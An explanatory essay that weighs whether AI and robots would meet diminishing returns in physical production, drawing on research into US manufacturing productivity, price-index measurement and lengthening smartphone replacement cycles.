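# Does AI face diminishing returns in the physical economy compared with software?

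## What does "diminishing returns" mean for AI in the physical economy?

Diminishing returns means that when more of one input is added and the others stay fixed, each addition yields less than the one before. A second farmhand may double what a small field yields, but a tenth adds little. This matters for AI because AI could supply a great deal of one input, intelligence, to an economy that also needs steel, energy, machines and hours of work. AI has progressed very fast at writing software, but people disagree sharply about whether AI and advanced robots would bring anything similar to physical production (making, building, moving, growing or extracting material things).

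Software and physical goods differ in how much a second copy costs. A program may take a team of engineers years to write, but each further copy costs only a little electricity and bandwidth. The same is true of data and digital media, which together with software make up the information goods. A second car takes another tonne or more of metal, glass and plastic, as well as more time on the assembly line and more hours of work. AI falls between the two. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. Even so, AI's costs have fallen at the pace of computing. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put the price of a given AI task at about half what it was six months earlier, while the capital that goes into American production grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024.

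Forecasts of AI's economic effect depend heavily on how these two speeds combine. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records to imagine that by 2030 AI had surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory. The economists forecast that GDP in that world would be growing 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate with precedents in the decades after the Second World War. Karger and colleagues found that more of the experts' disagreement came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from a similar premise and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output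 roughly every year. Part of the gap between these estimates comes from the choice of measure, since Binder counts things made and chooses not to convert them into GDP. If machines became almost free, physical output could grow much faster than GDP.

The dispute is older than today's AI. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, has argued since about 2008 that great advances in computing, "the world of bits", masked disappointing progress in "the world of atoms", including energy, transport and medicine, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014). The economist Tyler Cowen argued similarly in *The Great Stagnation* that rich countries had used up the easy sources of growth and that, apart from the internet, material life had changed little since 1953. The Econlib reviewer (2011) found some of the evidence dubious. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012)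 argued that electricity, the combustion engine and running water drove eighty years of fast productivity growth, while computers produced only a short revival, from 1996 to 2004. By 2021, Cowen thought new science was ending the slump, as he wrote in *The end of our 50-year stagnation*. Eli Dourado applied the older worry to AI in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, asking what would follow if it changed "everything except the economy". The opposing view is that the physical economy could grow quickly because factories can build more factories. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can expand if it reinvests all it makes, and Binder applies that calculation to an economy whose workers are robots.

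### Measuring output

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, after adjusting for price changes. Ten people who each work eight hours a day and together make 160 chairs produce two chairs per hour worked. If new saws let them make 240 chairs in the same time, they produce three, and their labour productivity rises by 50%. If they still make 160 chairs but charge more for them, their labour productivity stays the same.

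Labour productivity leaves out the cost of the saws. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measured inputs together, mainly labour and capital. Suppose wages and equipment each make up half of the workshop's costs, ignoring timber, and the saws add 40% to its equipment while hours stay the same. Combined inputs rise 20% and output rises 50%, so TFP rises 25% (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). If a factory replaced most of its workers with robots that cost nearly as much, its labour productivity could therefore rise enormously while its TFP hardly rose.

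Goods also change from year to year, and a quality-adjusted price corrects for that. Suppose this year's phone sells for $800, the same as last year's, but has a better camera and battery that buyers would have paid $80 more for. Statisticians who accept that valuation record a 10% fall in price. If shops sell the same number of phones as last year, measured output still rises by about 11%.

Two inputs are complements when each needs the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). If it has ten planes and ten pilots, hiring ten more pilots puts hardly any more planes in the air. Driverless taxis and taxis with drivers are closer to substitutes, so a city that has a hundred taxis with drivers and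 adds a hundred driverless ones can provide roughly twice as many rides. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere in between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The same reasoning applies to whole industries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that makes only think-pieces and buildings, where a hundredfold gain in writing speed might do no more than double total output because think-pieces can't replace buildings.

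### Four different claims

People who say that AI faces diminishing returns in the physical world may mean any of four things.

| Diminishing returns to | The claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter software adds less and less while machines, materials and hands stay the same | Output of a plant before and after it gets better software and nothing else; estimates of σ between thinking and physical inputs |
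| Machines | More machines add less and less while the number of workers stays the same | Output per machine as firms add equipment; whether robots can do the workers' jobs, and at what cost |
| Research | Each further improvement in a mature technology takes more research | Researchers or research spending per unit of improvement, over decades |
| Consumption | A further or better unit of a good is worth less to its buyer | What people pay for upgrades, how long they keep what they own, where their spending goes as prices fall |

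Kording and Marinescu give the clearest account of diminishing returns to intelligence, which they call intelligence saturation. In their account, intelligence improves the use of effectors, the roboticists' term for things that act on the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. It reduces how much of an effector's capacity is wasted, so the gains can't exceed that waste. Suppose an excavator could move 100 loads an hour but moves only 60 because its operator hesitates and misjudges. Halving the waste raises output to 80 loads, halving it again raises output to 90, and a third halving raises it to 95. Each step requires a better operator and adds half as much as the last. The argument seems sound for a single excavator. How soon the gains run out in a real economy is an empirical question, which Kording and Marinescu address by analogy. They take their figure for the elasticity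 between intelligence and physical inputs from a study of labour and capital in manufacturing.

A second excavator would raise the limit, but in today's economy it would need a second operator. Binder argues that building many more factories now would likewise be of little use, because nobody would be free to staff them. Returns to machines therefore diminish for as long as people cannot manufacture workers. If robots could do the operators' jobs, and other robots could build both the excavators and the robots, that constraint would disappear. Intelligence saturation would remain, because each excavator would still top out at 100 loads an hour, but there would be more excavators every year. Kording and Marinescu's claim about a fixed stock of machines is therefore compatible with Binder's claim about a growing one.

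Research is different again because it changes what a machine can do. Kording and Marinescu cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that the number of researchers has risen while the improvement each one delivers has fallen, in computer chips as well as in agriculture and medicine. Falling research productivity doesn't have to flatten progress. Chips got harder to improve but kept improving very rapidly because the industry kept adding researchers. A forecast based on research returns therefore also needs an assumption about how much research effort will be available, which abundant AI might change. The finding doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology.

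Kording and Marinescu count the decline in research productivity as evidence for intelligence saturation, but it fits that idea only loosely. Saturation concerns one task with its equipment held constant, whereas Bloom and co-authors compared successive problems, which probably got harder, over decades in which laboratories also gained far better instruments and computers.

Diminishing returns in consumption depend on what people want. A household with one refrigerator gets less from a second, and most owners of a phone that already takes good pictures gain little from a sharper camera. Gordon means something like this when he describes the inventions since 2000 as smaller and smarter devices that do not change lives as electric light or indoor plumbing did. He may be right even if engineers keep making phones better and cheaper as fast as before, since customers can still choose to keep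 their old ones for another year. Consumers' returns also diminish separately for each good. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so a glut of phones would be little evidence about the demand for houses. And while an automated economy was expanding, much of its output would go to other factories, which buy machines for the income they produce.

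A single fact can seem to support several of these claims. Gordon observes that passenger planes have flown no faster since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and now fly somewhat slower to save fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so engineers knew how to go faster, but too few travellers would pay what the speed cost. That counts against the explanation that research into speed had stopped producing results. Thiel, who counts supersonic travel among the disappointments, points first to regulation, saying in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company* that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". None of these explanations is that planes stopped getting faster because designers lacked intelligence or airlines lacked pilots.

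### Level, growth and acceleration

Forecasts also differ in whether they predict the level of output (how much an economy makes in a year), its growth rate (the percentage by which the level rises each year), or acceleration (a rise in the growth rate). *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), starts from the fact that American income per person has grown steadily, by about 2% a year, for 150 years. Electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers each greatly raised the level, but none permanently raised the growth rate. They may have kept it from falling. Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, under which an economy has to run faster and faster just to keep growing at 2%. Earlier history does contain acceleration. In Gordon's figures for the leading economy (Britain until 1906, then the United States), income per person took more than a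 century after 1800 to almost double, then doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957.

A large one-time gain in GDP can leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19% higher. Spread over twenty years, that gain adds a little under 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and then the boost ends. A small but lasting increase in the growth rate can eventually produce a larger gain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion rather than $43.7 trillion, and the gap would keep widening.

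The essay *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts both a one-time gain and sustained growth. In its first stage, AI directs human workers, who raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That equals about 116 years of growth at 2%, but it happens only once, because workers who already have the best possible instructions can't gain another tenfold from better ones. In the second stage, robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Output that doubles every year grows tenfold in under three and a half years and a thousandfold in ten, but its growth rate stays constant. Growth would accelerate only if the doubling time shrank, for instance because the robots also invented better robots, and even then the acceleration need not be quick. Jones presents simulations that combine such feedback with tasks that stay hard to automate, and they indicate that growth could "explode — but slowly".

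Economists could not tell from early statistics which of these was under way. An economy making a one-off tenfold gain over ten years would grow by about 26% a year, and so would an economy at the start of permanent 26% growth. After another ten years, the first economy, back at 2% growth, would have about twelve times its original output, and the second would have a hundred times.

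## Has productivity in making goods stopped growing?

By official measures, manufacturing productivity has almost stopped growing in the United States. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) calculate from government data that manufacturing's total factor productivity (TFP) rose 1.2% a year between 1987 and 2009, faster than the 0.9% for the private economy as a whole. Between 2009 and 2023 it fell slightly, while the private economy's TFP kept rising at 0.8% a year. If it had kept its earlier pace, manufacturing would have produced about 18% more from the same inputs by 2023.

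Growth in labour productivity fell more steeply. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, find that output per hour in American manufacturing grew 3.3% a year from 1987 to 2010, then shrank 0.3% a year until 2023. Total output stalled even earlier. On official figures, American factories made no more in 2023 than in 2000, although GDP grew 57%.

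The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the productivity figures, compares whole business cycles so that booms and recessions distort the trend less. The first four rows below come from a March 2026 BLS article, and the last from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Business cycle | Growth in manufacturing output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | 2.2 |
| 1990–2001 | 3.7 |
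| 2001–2007 | 4.7 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.1 |
| 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 0.3 |

Output per hour in American manufacturing was nearly 6% lower at the end of 2024 than at the end of 2010. It then rose briefly. In the third quarter of 2025, it was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics called the best result since early 2011, excluding the pandemic. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* included manufacturing among the sectors where growth had strengthened and discussed a possible productivity revival.

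The upturn has since faded. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturing output per hour was 0.1% lower than a year earlier, according to BLS, while in nonfarm business as a whole it was 2.4% higher. Output per hour rose 1.3% among makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, and fell 1.0% among makers of nondurables, such as food and fuel. Part of the earlier optimism also rested on figures that the Federal Reserve later lowered. Its annual revision cut the rise in manufacturing output since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6%, according to *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* (Chinn, 2026).

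The detailed figures for 2025 are mixed too. Output per hour rose in 39 of the 80 manufacturing industries covered by BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries across the whole economy, led by wholesale trade, according to a Targeted News Service summary of figures BLS published in November 2026. A year or two of such data is too little to show much about AI's effect in factories, since ordinary revisions are as large as the changes themselves.

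### Do the statistics miss better goods?

Statisticians measure output by dividing factories' sales revenue by a price index. If televisions get better and the index doesn't account for the improvement, the statistics understate output by that amount. Atalay and colleagues argue that this happens on a large scale in American manufacturing.

The paper first breaks down the measured growth by industry. Each industry's contribution is its TFP growth multiplied by its share of manufacturing output. Makers of computers and electronics raised their TFP 7.4% a year between 1997 and 2009. They produced 12.3% of manufacturing output in 2000, and at that share they added about 0.9 percentage points a year to the sector's growth. After 2009 their TFP grew only 0.8% a year. Their share had fallen to 5.5% by 2023, and at that share they added about 0.04 points a year. The rest of manufacturing has had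 almost no TFP growth since 1987, except for a few years in the early 2000s.

If those figures are right, most of manufacturing had hardly any TFP growth even before about 2009. That would be odd for a sector that does more than two thirds of corporate research and development (R&D). Atalay and colleagues think the figures are wrong, and they look for the error in the price indices.

BLS publishes separate price indices for what households pay and what producers charge. It puts more effort into correcting the consumer indices for quality, probably because tax brackets and pensions depend on them. The most thorough method, hedonic adjustment, uses a statistical model to estimate how much buyers will pay for each feature of a product, such as a larger screen. BLS applies it to 36 of 273 consumer categories but to only three narrow producer categories, two of which it added in 2016 and 2018.

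Televisions are the extreme case. Their consumer price index fell by 15.4% a year between 1997 and 2023. At that rate, a television as good as a $1,000 set from 1997 would have cost less than $20 in 2023. The price index for American producers of audio and video equipment fell by 1.1% a year, which would have lowered the price only to about $750. The producer index also covers products other than televisions, but the consumer indices for those products fell quickly too. Across all durable goods, prices rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster on the producer and import indices than on the consumer ones.

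Only part of the 2.6 points should be added to TFP growth, because factories also buy goods whose quality improvements the price indices miss. Suppose the index for laptops misses quality improvements of 3% a year. A laptop maker's output then grows 3 points faster than the statistics record. But if components account for 40% of its costs and their price indices also miss improvements of 3% a year, its total inputs grow 1.2 points faster than recorded. The statistics therefore understate its TFP growth by 1.8 points. Atalay and colleagues make this calculation for the whole economy using input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry.

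The 2025 version of *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* estimated that official figures understated TFP growth by 1.7 percentage points a year in durable goods and 0.4 points in nondurables. The latest version (2026) lowers those estimates to 1.4 and 0.3 points. In the 2025 version, corrected manufacturing TFP grew 2.3% a year between 1997 and 2009 and 0.6% a year between 2009 and 2023. The smaller corrections in the 2026 version would presumably lower both rates a little.

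Atalay and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they infer missed quality improvements from the gap between consumer and producer price indices. The gap could instead arise because consumer indices exaggerate how much televisions and computers have improved. They think this unlikely, because the few studies that track the features and prices of individual products also find that producer indices miss improvements. Another possible explanation is that households buy different products than businesses do, and the prices of those products fall faster. But when Atalay and colleagues limited the comparison to goods sold mostly to households, they found the same pattern.

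Imports are a bigger problem. Many of the televisions and phones sold in America are made abroad, and Atalay and colleagues assume that price indices miss as much improvement in American goods as in imported ones. But for telephones, the import index fell much more slowly than the American producers' index, which suggests that the import index may miss more improvement. If so, part of the growth that the correction adds took place in Asian factories. The official figures probably still understate growth in American manufacturing, but the size of the error is uncertain.

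A constant measurement error can't explain a slowdown, whatever its size. Suppose official output per hour grew 3% a year before 2010 and not at all afterwards, while the price indices failed to capture 1 percentage point of improvement every year. True growth was then 4% before 2010 and 1% after. Over thirteen years, the missing point would raise the level of output per hour 14% above the official figure, but growth would still have slowed by 3 points. The error could explain part of the slowdown only if it had grown around 2010.

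Gordon and Ryu make this reply and argue that the error has shrunk, because statisticians have become better at allowing for quality. They apply the corrections that Atalay and colleagues propose, except for computers, where they follow the economist David Byrne. The corrections add 1.6 percentage points a year to growth before 2010 and 1.0 point after, which makes the slowdown slightly larger.

| Manufacturing output per hour, from Gordon and Ryu | Earlier growth, % a year | Later growth, % a year | Slowdown, points |
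|---|---|---|---|
| Official prices, split at 2010 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 3.6 |
| Corrected prices, split at 2010 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Corrected prices, split at 2005 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| The same, without computers and electronics | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

They prefer to split the period at 2005 because of the 2008–09 recession. Manufacturers cut working hours by more than their output had fallen, so output per hour jumped 8% between 2009 and 2010, and then they rehired. Starting a comparison at that unusual 2010 peak makes later productivity growth look weaker than it was.

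Atalay and colleagues agree that their corrections do not explain the slowdown, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Measured with better price data, productivity in American manufacturing is still growing, but at perhaps a third of its earlier rate or less.

### Why did growth slow?

One possible explanation is a technical ceiling, where the best factories already do nearly everything that known methods allow and research yields few new methods. AI would then be less likely to transform manufacturing, unless it could do the research. But growth can also stop well below any ceiling, for instance if firms lose their customers or stop buying new equipment.

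Gordon and Ryu consider imports the most important cause. Between 2000 and 2010, as imports from China, Mexico and elsewhere rose sharply, American manufacturing employment fell from 17.3 million to 11.5 million. Clothing output fell 71% and furniture output 38%. In their account, lost sales reduced profits, which led firms to spend less on equipment and research. Moving production abroad also removed the daily contact between engineers and factories that leads to many improvements. Across the 18 industries other than computers, those that lost more of their market to imports tended to have weaker output growth in that decade, with a correlation of −0.69.

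Productivity kept growing fast while the imports were arriving and stalled only afterwards. Gordon and Ryu suggest that plant closures kept the average rising. If two lamp factories work the same number of hours, and one makes 10 lamps an hour while the other makes 20, the average is 15. If imports drive the slower one out of business, the average rises to 20, even though the remaining factory is no faster than before. Each closure gives this gain only once. In the decade after 2000, output grew 1% a year on corrected prices while hours fell 4% a year, which fits this account. However, Gordon and Ryu can't measure how much of the growth came from closures, because their data cover industries, not individual plants. If much of it did, real improvement in factories had slowed well before 2010.

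Imports can't be the whole explanation, as Gordon and Ryu note. By 2018, imports supplied 97% of the American clothing market but only 5% of the market for petroleum products. Yet productivity growth slowed more in petroleum, from 6.0% a year before 2005 to −0.1% after, than in clothing, where it fell from 5.1% to 0.9%. The correlation they report is also with output, and an industry that was already falling behind would have attracted more imports. To the extent that imports are to blame, the slowdown doesn't imply a technical ceiling, because factories in other countries still made the goods.

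The end of the computer boom explains nearly all of the slowdown in official TFP but, by Gordon and Ryu's estimate, less than a third of the slowdown in labour productivity (output per hour). The two can differ because extra equipment and materials raise output per hour but not TFP. In industries other than computers, official TFP growth was close to zero before and after 2009, but growth in output per hour slowed by 2.9 percentage points, measured with official prices. Nearly all of that slowdown must have come from firms adding equipment and bought-in parts more slowly.

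Growth in manufacturers' real investment also fell after 2005, from 5.0% to 1.0% a year, while output growth fell from 4.1% to 1.3%. Gordon and Ryu mention research that attributes much of the weak investment to companies spending their profits on share buybacks. If that is right, American factories fell behind what existing technology would have allowed. But firms also invest less when their sales stop growing, or when new machines are hardly better than the old ones. If new machines were hardly better, weak investment would be a result of slow technical progress. We can't distinguish these explanations from the figures alone.

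The computer industry's own productivity growth slowed partly because chips became harder to improve and partly because production moved abroad. Gordon and Ryu cite the finding that keeping up the old pace of chip improvement took 18 times as many researchers as four decades earlier. By 2018, imports supplied 84% of the American market for computers and electronics. Manufacturers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had become better at raising output quickly and catching defects early, and they had subsidies and nearby suppliers. Wages were not the main reason for the move, since labour makes up only about 5% of the cost of making computer hardware. When production moves to Taiwan, its later improvements drop out of American productivity statistics, even if they continue as fast as before. Productivity in what remained in the United States still grew by 7.2% a year between 2010 and 2023 on corrected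 prices, compared with 19.4% between 1987 and 2000.

Regulation may have held back particular industries. Food manufacturers increased their capital by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2023 but their output by only 0.2%. Gordon and Ryu connect this with a 2011 law that made the companies responsible for preventing contamination, which meant more inspections and paperwork. Refineries and carmakers spent heavily on cutting pollution. Cleaner air and safer food have value but mostly don't count as factory output, so some of this lost productivity is a shift towards benefits that the statistics leave out. Manufacturers also complain that they can't find enough skilled technicians, and more than 400,000 factory jobs were open in the third quarter of 2025. Capable AI or robots might ease that shortage, although robots made up only 1.1% of manufacturers' equipment spending in 2021.

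### Is research yielding less?

The best evidence for something like a technical ceiling comes from *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026), which examines which firms slowed down. According to one popular theory, the best firms keep advancing while the rest fail to keep up, which would mean that the technology exists but spreads too slowly. If ideas are getting harder to find, the leading firms should slow down too.

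Lashkari and Pearce, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, matched the accounts of listed companies to BLS data on their industries. They classed the largest tenth of firms by employment in each industry as leaders and the rest as followers. They also separated the four industries with the fastest productivity growth before 2007, which included computers and transport equipment, from the slower ones. Productivity rose among both leaders and followers, in fast and slow industries, until 2007 and then flattened. Slow industries accounted for about 70% of the slowdown in labour productivity, so it extended well beyond computers. However, leading firms in the fast industries accounted for nearly half of the slowdown in TFP, which is closer to what Atalay and colleagues found. Gordon and Ryu's figures, which are for industries rather than individual firms, also show labour productivity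 growth slowing in all 19 industries they cover.

The result changes if leaders are defined as the most productive firms instead of the largest. Those firms kept improving after 2010, which would not happen if manufacturing as a whole had reached its limit. Lashkari and Pearce reply that they are mostly small firms, so they add little to the total, and that the list changes a lot from year to year. A small firm can join it after one unusually good year and drop out after the next, which makes it hard to tell whether the highest achievable productivity is really rising. But better methods may still exist that large firms have not adopted.

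Lashkari and Pearce then looked at R&D. Spending on it rose across manufacturing while productivity growth fell, so a lack of research effort doesn't seem to be the problem. They estimated how much productivity rises when a firm or an industry does 1% more research. The effect was larger for 1987–2006 than for the whole period up to 2022, so it must have been weaker after 2006. They conclude that research has become less productive.

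Harder problems would explain the fall in measured returns to research, but so would several other things. An American company may design a product at home and have it made in Asia, so American data include the research but miss much of the gain in production. A carmaker's engineers may spend years meeting emissions rules, which improves the air more than it raises measured output. Price indices may also miss the improvements that research brings, although this would explain a decline only if the error were growing. Since all these things happened in the same years, the fall in measured returns probably overstates how much harder it has become to find better ways of making things.

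Even if the finding is correct, progress doesn't have to stop, since manufacturers could do more research, as chipmakers did. The finding is also weak evidence for or against intelligence saturation, because factories' machines and workers changed over these years along with their software.

### Other countries and construction

If American manufacturing had slowed because of a technical ceiling, advanced factories elsewhere should sooner or later have reached it too. China is the hardest case to interpret. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reports in *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026) that China now accounts for nearly a quarter of world output in ten advanced industries and leads in seven of them. Those figures measure output, which a country can raise by building more factories and hiring more workers even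 if each worker produces no more than before. A poorer country can also raise its productivity for decades by adopting methods that richer countries already use. So we can't tell from China's rise whether the best methods are still improving. It does show how much physical output can grow with mostly existing methods, as long as there are workers to staff the factories. Binder expects robots to remove the need for those workers.

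Gordon and Ryu cite studies finding that the same wave of Chinese imports closed inefficient plants in Europe and shifted Canadian manufacturing towards more productive firms. Both findings support their argument that closures can raise average productivity for a while without any plant becoming more productive.

According to official figures, output per worker in American construction was lower in 2020 than in 1970, a far longer decline than the one in manufacturing. Imports can hardly explain this, because almost nobody imports a finished house or road. The decline also does not prove that there is a technical ceiling, since each site is different, local rules vary from town to town, and price indices for buildings are even harder to correct for quality than those for televisions.

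## What do longer replacement cycles for phones and other devices show?

People keep their smartphones about a year longer than they did a decade ago, but this alone doesn't show diminishing returns in physical goods. A common explanation is that new models have stopped improving much, which would be a sign of diminishing returns. People also wait longer when new phones cost more or old ones last longer, and neither means that engineers have run out of improvements.

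The worldwide replacement cycle, the average time between buying a phone and buying its replacement, fell from 2.9 years in 2009 to 2.4 years in 2013 and stayed there until 2015. It then lengthened to 3.7 years by 2022, according to *How Often Do People Upgrade Their Phone?*, compiled by SellCell, a company that helps people sell used phones. The market research firm Counterpoint Research puts the peak a little later, at 43.4 months (3.6 years) in 2023, with 43.0 months in 2024. In November 2025, it forecast a gradual decline to 40.4 months by 2029.

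Counterpoint soon changed its view, reporting in February 2026 that cycles had reached nearly four years, in a statement carried by MacDailyNews' *Nearly 1 in 4 active smartphones is an Apple iPhone*. Part of the jump from 43 months may reflect a change of method, since the newer figure comes from Counterpoint's tracker of phones in use. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* then predicted that a memory chip shortage would lengthen cycles to well beyond four years. In October, Shabeer's (2026) *Smartphone Replacement Cycle Hits 4 Years in 2026* also described the cycle as approaching four years.

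Other sources use slightly different measures. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate / Cycle Forecast by 88 Countries* gives a replacement rate of 23.7% for 2024. If that is the share of all phones in use that owners replaced that year, the average cycle was about 4.2 years (1 / 0.237). Figures from the insurer Assurant, reproduced by SellCell, show that the average age of American phones at trade-in or upgrade rose from 3.16 years in 2020 to 3.84 years in the first three quarters of 2025. Yet the consumer site Reviews.org found that Americans keep a phone for only 32 months, or 2.7 years (Sellers, 2026, *The average smartphone lifespan has jumped 10% year-over-year, reaching 32 months*).

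Two estimates for the same country therefore differ by more than a year. Changes within one series are more reliable than comparisons between series, and in most series the replacement cycle has lengthened considerably.

Cars are harder to compare with phones because most pass through several owners. Analysts usually report the average age of cars on the road instead of a replacement cycle. In the United States, that average rose from 11.5 years in 2015 to 12.8 years in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility, which tracks vehicle registrations. The average rises when cars last longer, but also when fewer people can afford a new one.

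### Phone sales in 2026 and 2027

In its December forecast, the market research firm IDC expects phone sales to fall by a quarter in two years (Gangwar 2026, *Your next phone could be 30% pricier in 2027*). IDC gives some of the figures below directly, and the others follow from its percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped, millions | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
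| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Smartphone revenue, $ billions | 577 | 638 | 650 |
| Personal computers shipped, millions | 296 | 255 | 227 |

These would be the lowest annual phone sales since 2012 and the lowest computer sales since 2005. Dull products might seem the obvious cause. In *I've reviewed smartphones for 10 years. Don't waste your money upgrading*, Cerejo (2026) complains of minor hardware upgrades at higher prices and calls some of the year's launches the most boring yet.

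The higher prices probably matter much more than the boredom. Memory cost phone makers about 350% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI data centres use the same kinds of chips, and memory makers could not expand fast enough to supply everyone. AI orders and long-term supply agreements now account for about half of the available memory. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) adds a smaller cause, the war between the United States and Iran, which raised oil and transport prices.

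The lost sales are mostly of cheap phones. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 because makers who already earned very little on them stopped offering them. IDC expects sales of Android phones to fall 15.8% in 2027, but sales of iPhones to fall only 2.8%. Small improvements don't seem to be what is keeping buyers away, because sales of expensive phones have held up best even though their owners already have excellent screens and cameras.

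The disappearance of cheap phones also raises the average price, even if no individual phone gets more expensive. A shop that sells one phone for $150 and another for $750 has an average price of $450. If it stops stocking the cheaper one, its average rises to $750. This may partly explain why IDC's average price rises 29% in 2026, while Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026) reports a 15% rise from Counterpoint.

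Small delays in replacement can also cause large drops in annual sales. If everyone who planned to replace a phone in 2026 waited seven weeks longer, purchases planned for the last seven weeks of the year would move to 2027, and replacement sales in 2026 would fall by 13%. That is close to the whole decline IDC expects for the year.

Some of the decline may have other causes. TechRadar's *Smartphone shipments have dropped to a 14-year low* cites a report that people are keeping phones longer than analysts had estimated, and that memory costs are not the only reason. But it is hard to tell whether owners are content with their old phones or dislike the new prices, so the years before the shortage are a better test of whether slower innovation lengthened the cycle.

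### Why did people keep phones longer before the shortage?

A simple calculation shows why the replacement cycle is hard to interpret. Suppose a new phone costs $600, and each year of age makes a phone worth $200 a year less to its owner than the newest model, partly because new models are better and partly because its battery wears out. An owner who buys a phone every year spends $600 a year and is never far behind. An owner who waits five years spends $120 a year but has an old phone for much of that time.

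If the price is *P*, the yearly loss of value is *v* and the cycle lasts *T* years, the owner's average annual cost is *P/T + vT/2*. The first part is spending on phones, and the second is the average cost of having an older one. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*P/v*)

With a price of $600 and a loss of $200, the best cycle is about 2.4 years, roughly the world average in 2013. The cycle would lengthen to 3.7 years if the yearly loss fell to about $88, which could happen because new phones improved more slowly or because old ones wore out more slowly. It would also lengthen to 3.7 years if the loss stayed at $200 and the price rose to about $1,370. So we can't tell from the cycle's length alone which of these things happened.

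Advertised phone prices did not rise nearly that much. In *Getting Smart About Phones*, Aizcorbe, Byrne and Sichel (2019) calculate from IDC data that the average US price of a smartphone without a contract fell by about 1% a year between 2010 and 2018. But many customers did not pay that price early in the period. Phone companies took $200 to $300 off for customers who signed a long contract, and recovered the money through higher monthly bills. These subsidies became less common from 2013 and had mostly disappeared by 2018.

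Aizcorbe and colleagues give the example of an early iPhone that cost $199 with a two-year contract or $499 without one. In their illustration, the phone company recovers the $300 difference by adding $12.50 to the monthly bill for two years. If the bill stayed the same after the contract ended, a customer who kept the old phone still paid the extra $12.50 a month, so replacing the phone cost only $199 more than keeping it. Once phone companies dropped the subsidies and the higher bills, replacing it cost the full $499.

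In the calculation above, raising the price buyers pay from $199 to $499 lengthens the best replacement cycle by 58%. The actual worldwide cycle lengthened by 54%, from 2.4 to 3.7 years. The end of subsidies could therefore have had an effect as large as the whole increase, even if phones had kept improving at the same rate.

But it can't have been the only cause. The worldwide cycle lengthened from 3.0 years in 2018 to 3.7 in 2022, when American subsidies had nearly gone. The age of American phones at trade-in also kept rising after 2020. In China, the cycle lengthened from about 20 months in 2016–2018 to at least 36 months in 2024, according to SellCell's sources. Interest-free payment plans, which are common in the United States and Britain, also reduce the effect of high prices.

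Kang (2024), in Counterpoint's *Smartphone Replacement Cycle Forecast, 2016*, writes that people are keeping phones longer partly because new ones are not drastically different to use, so many are content with the phones they have. Kang also lists the pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine and the high energy prices that followed. This is informed opinion, and Kang doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed, but smaller improvements plausibly played some part.

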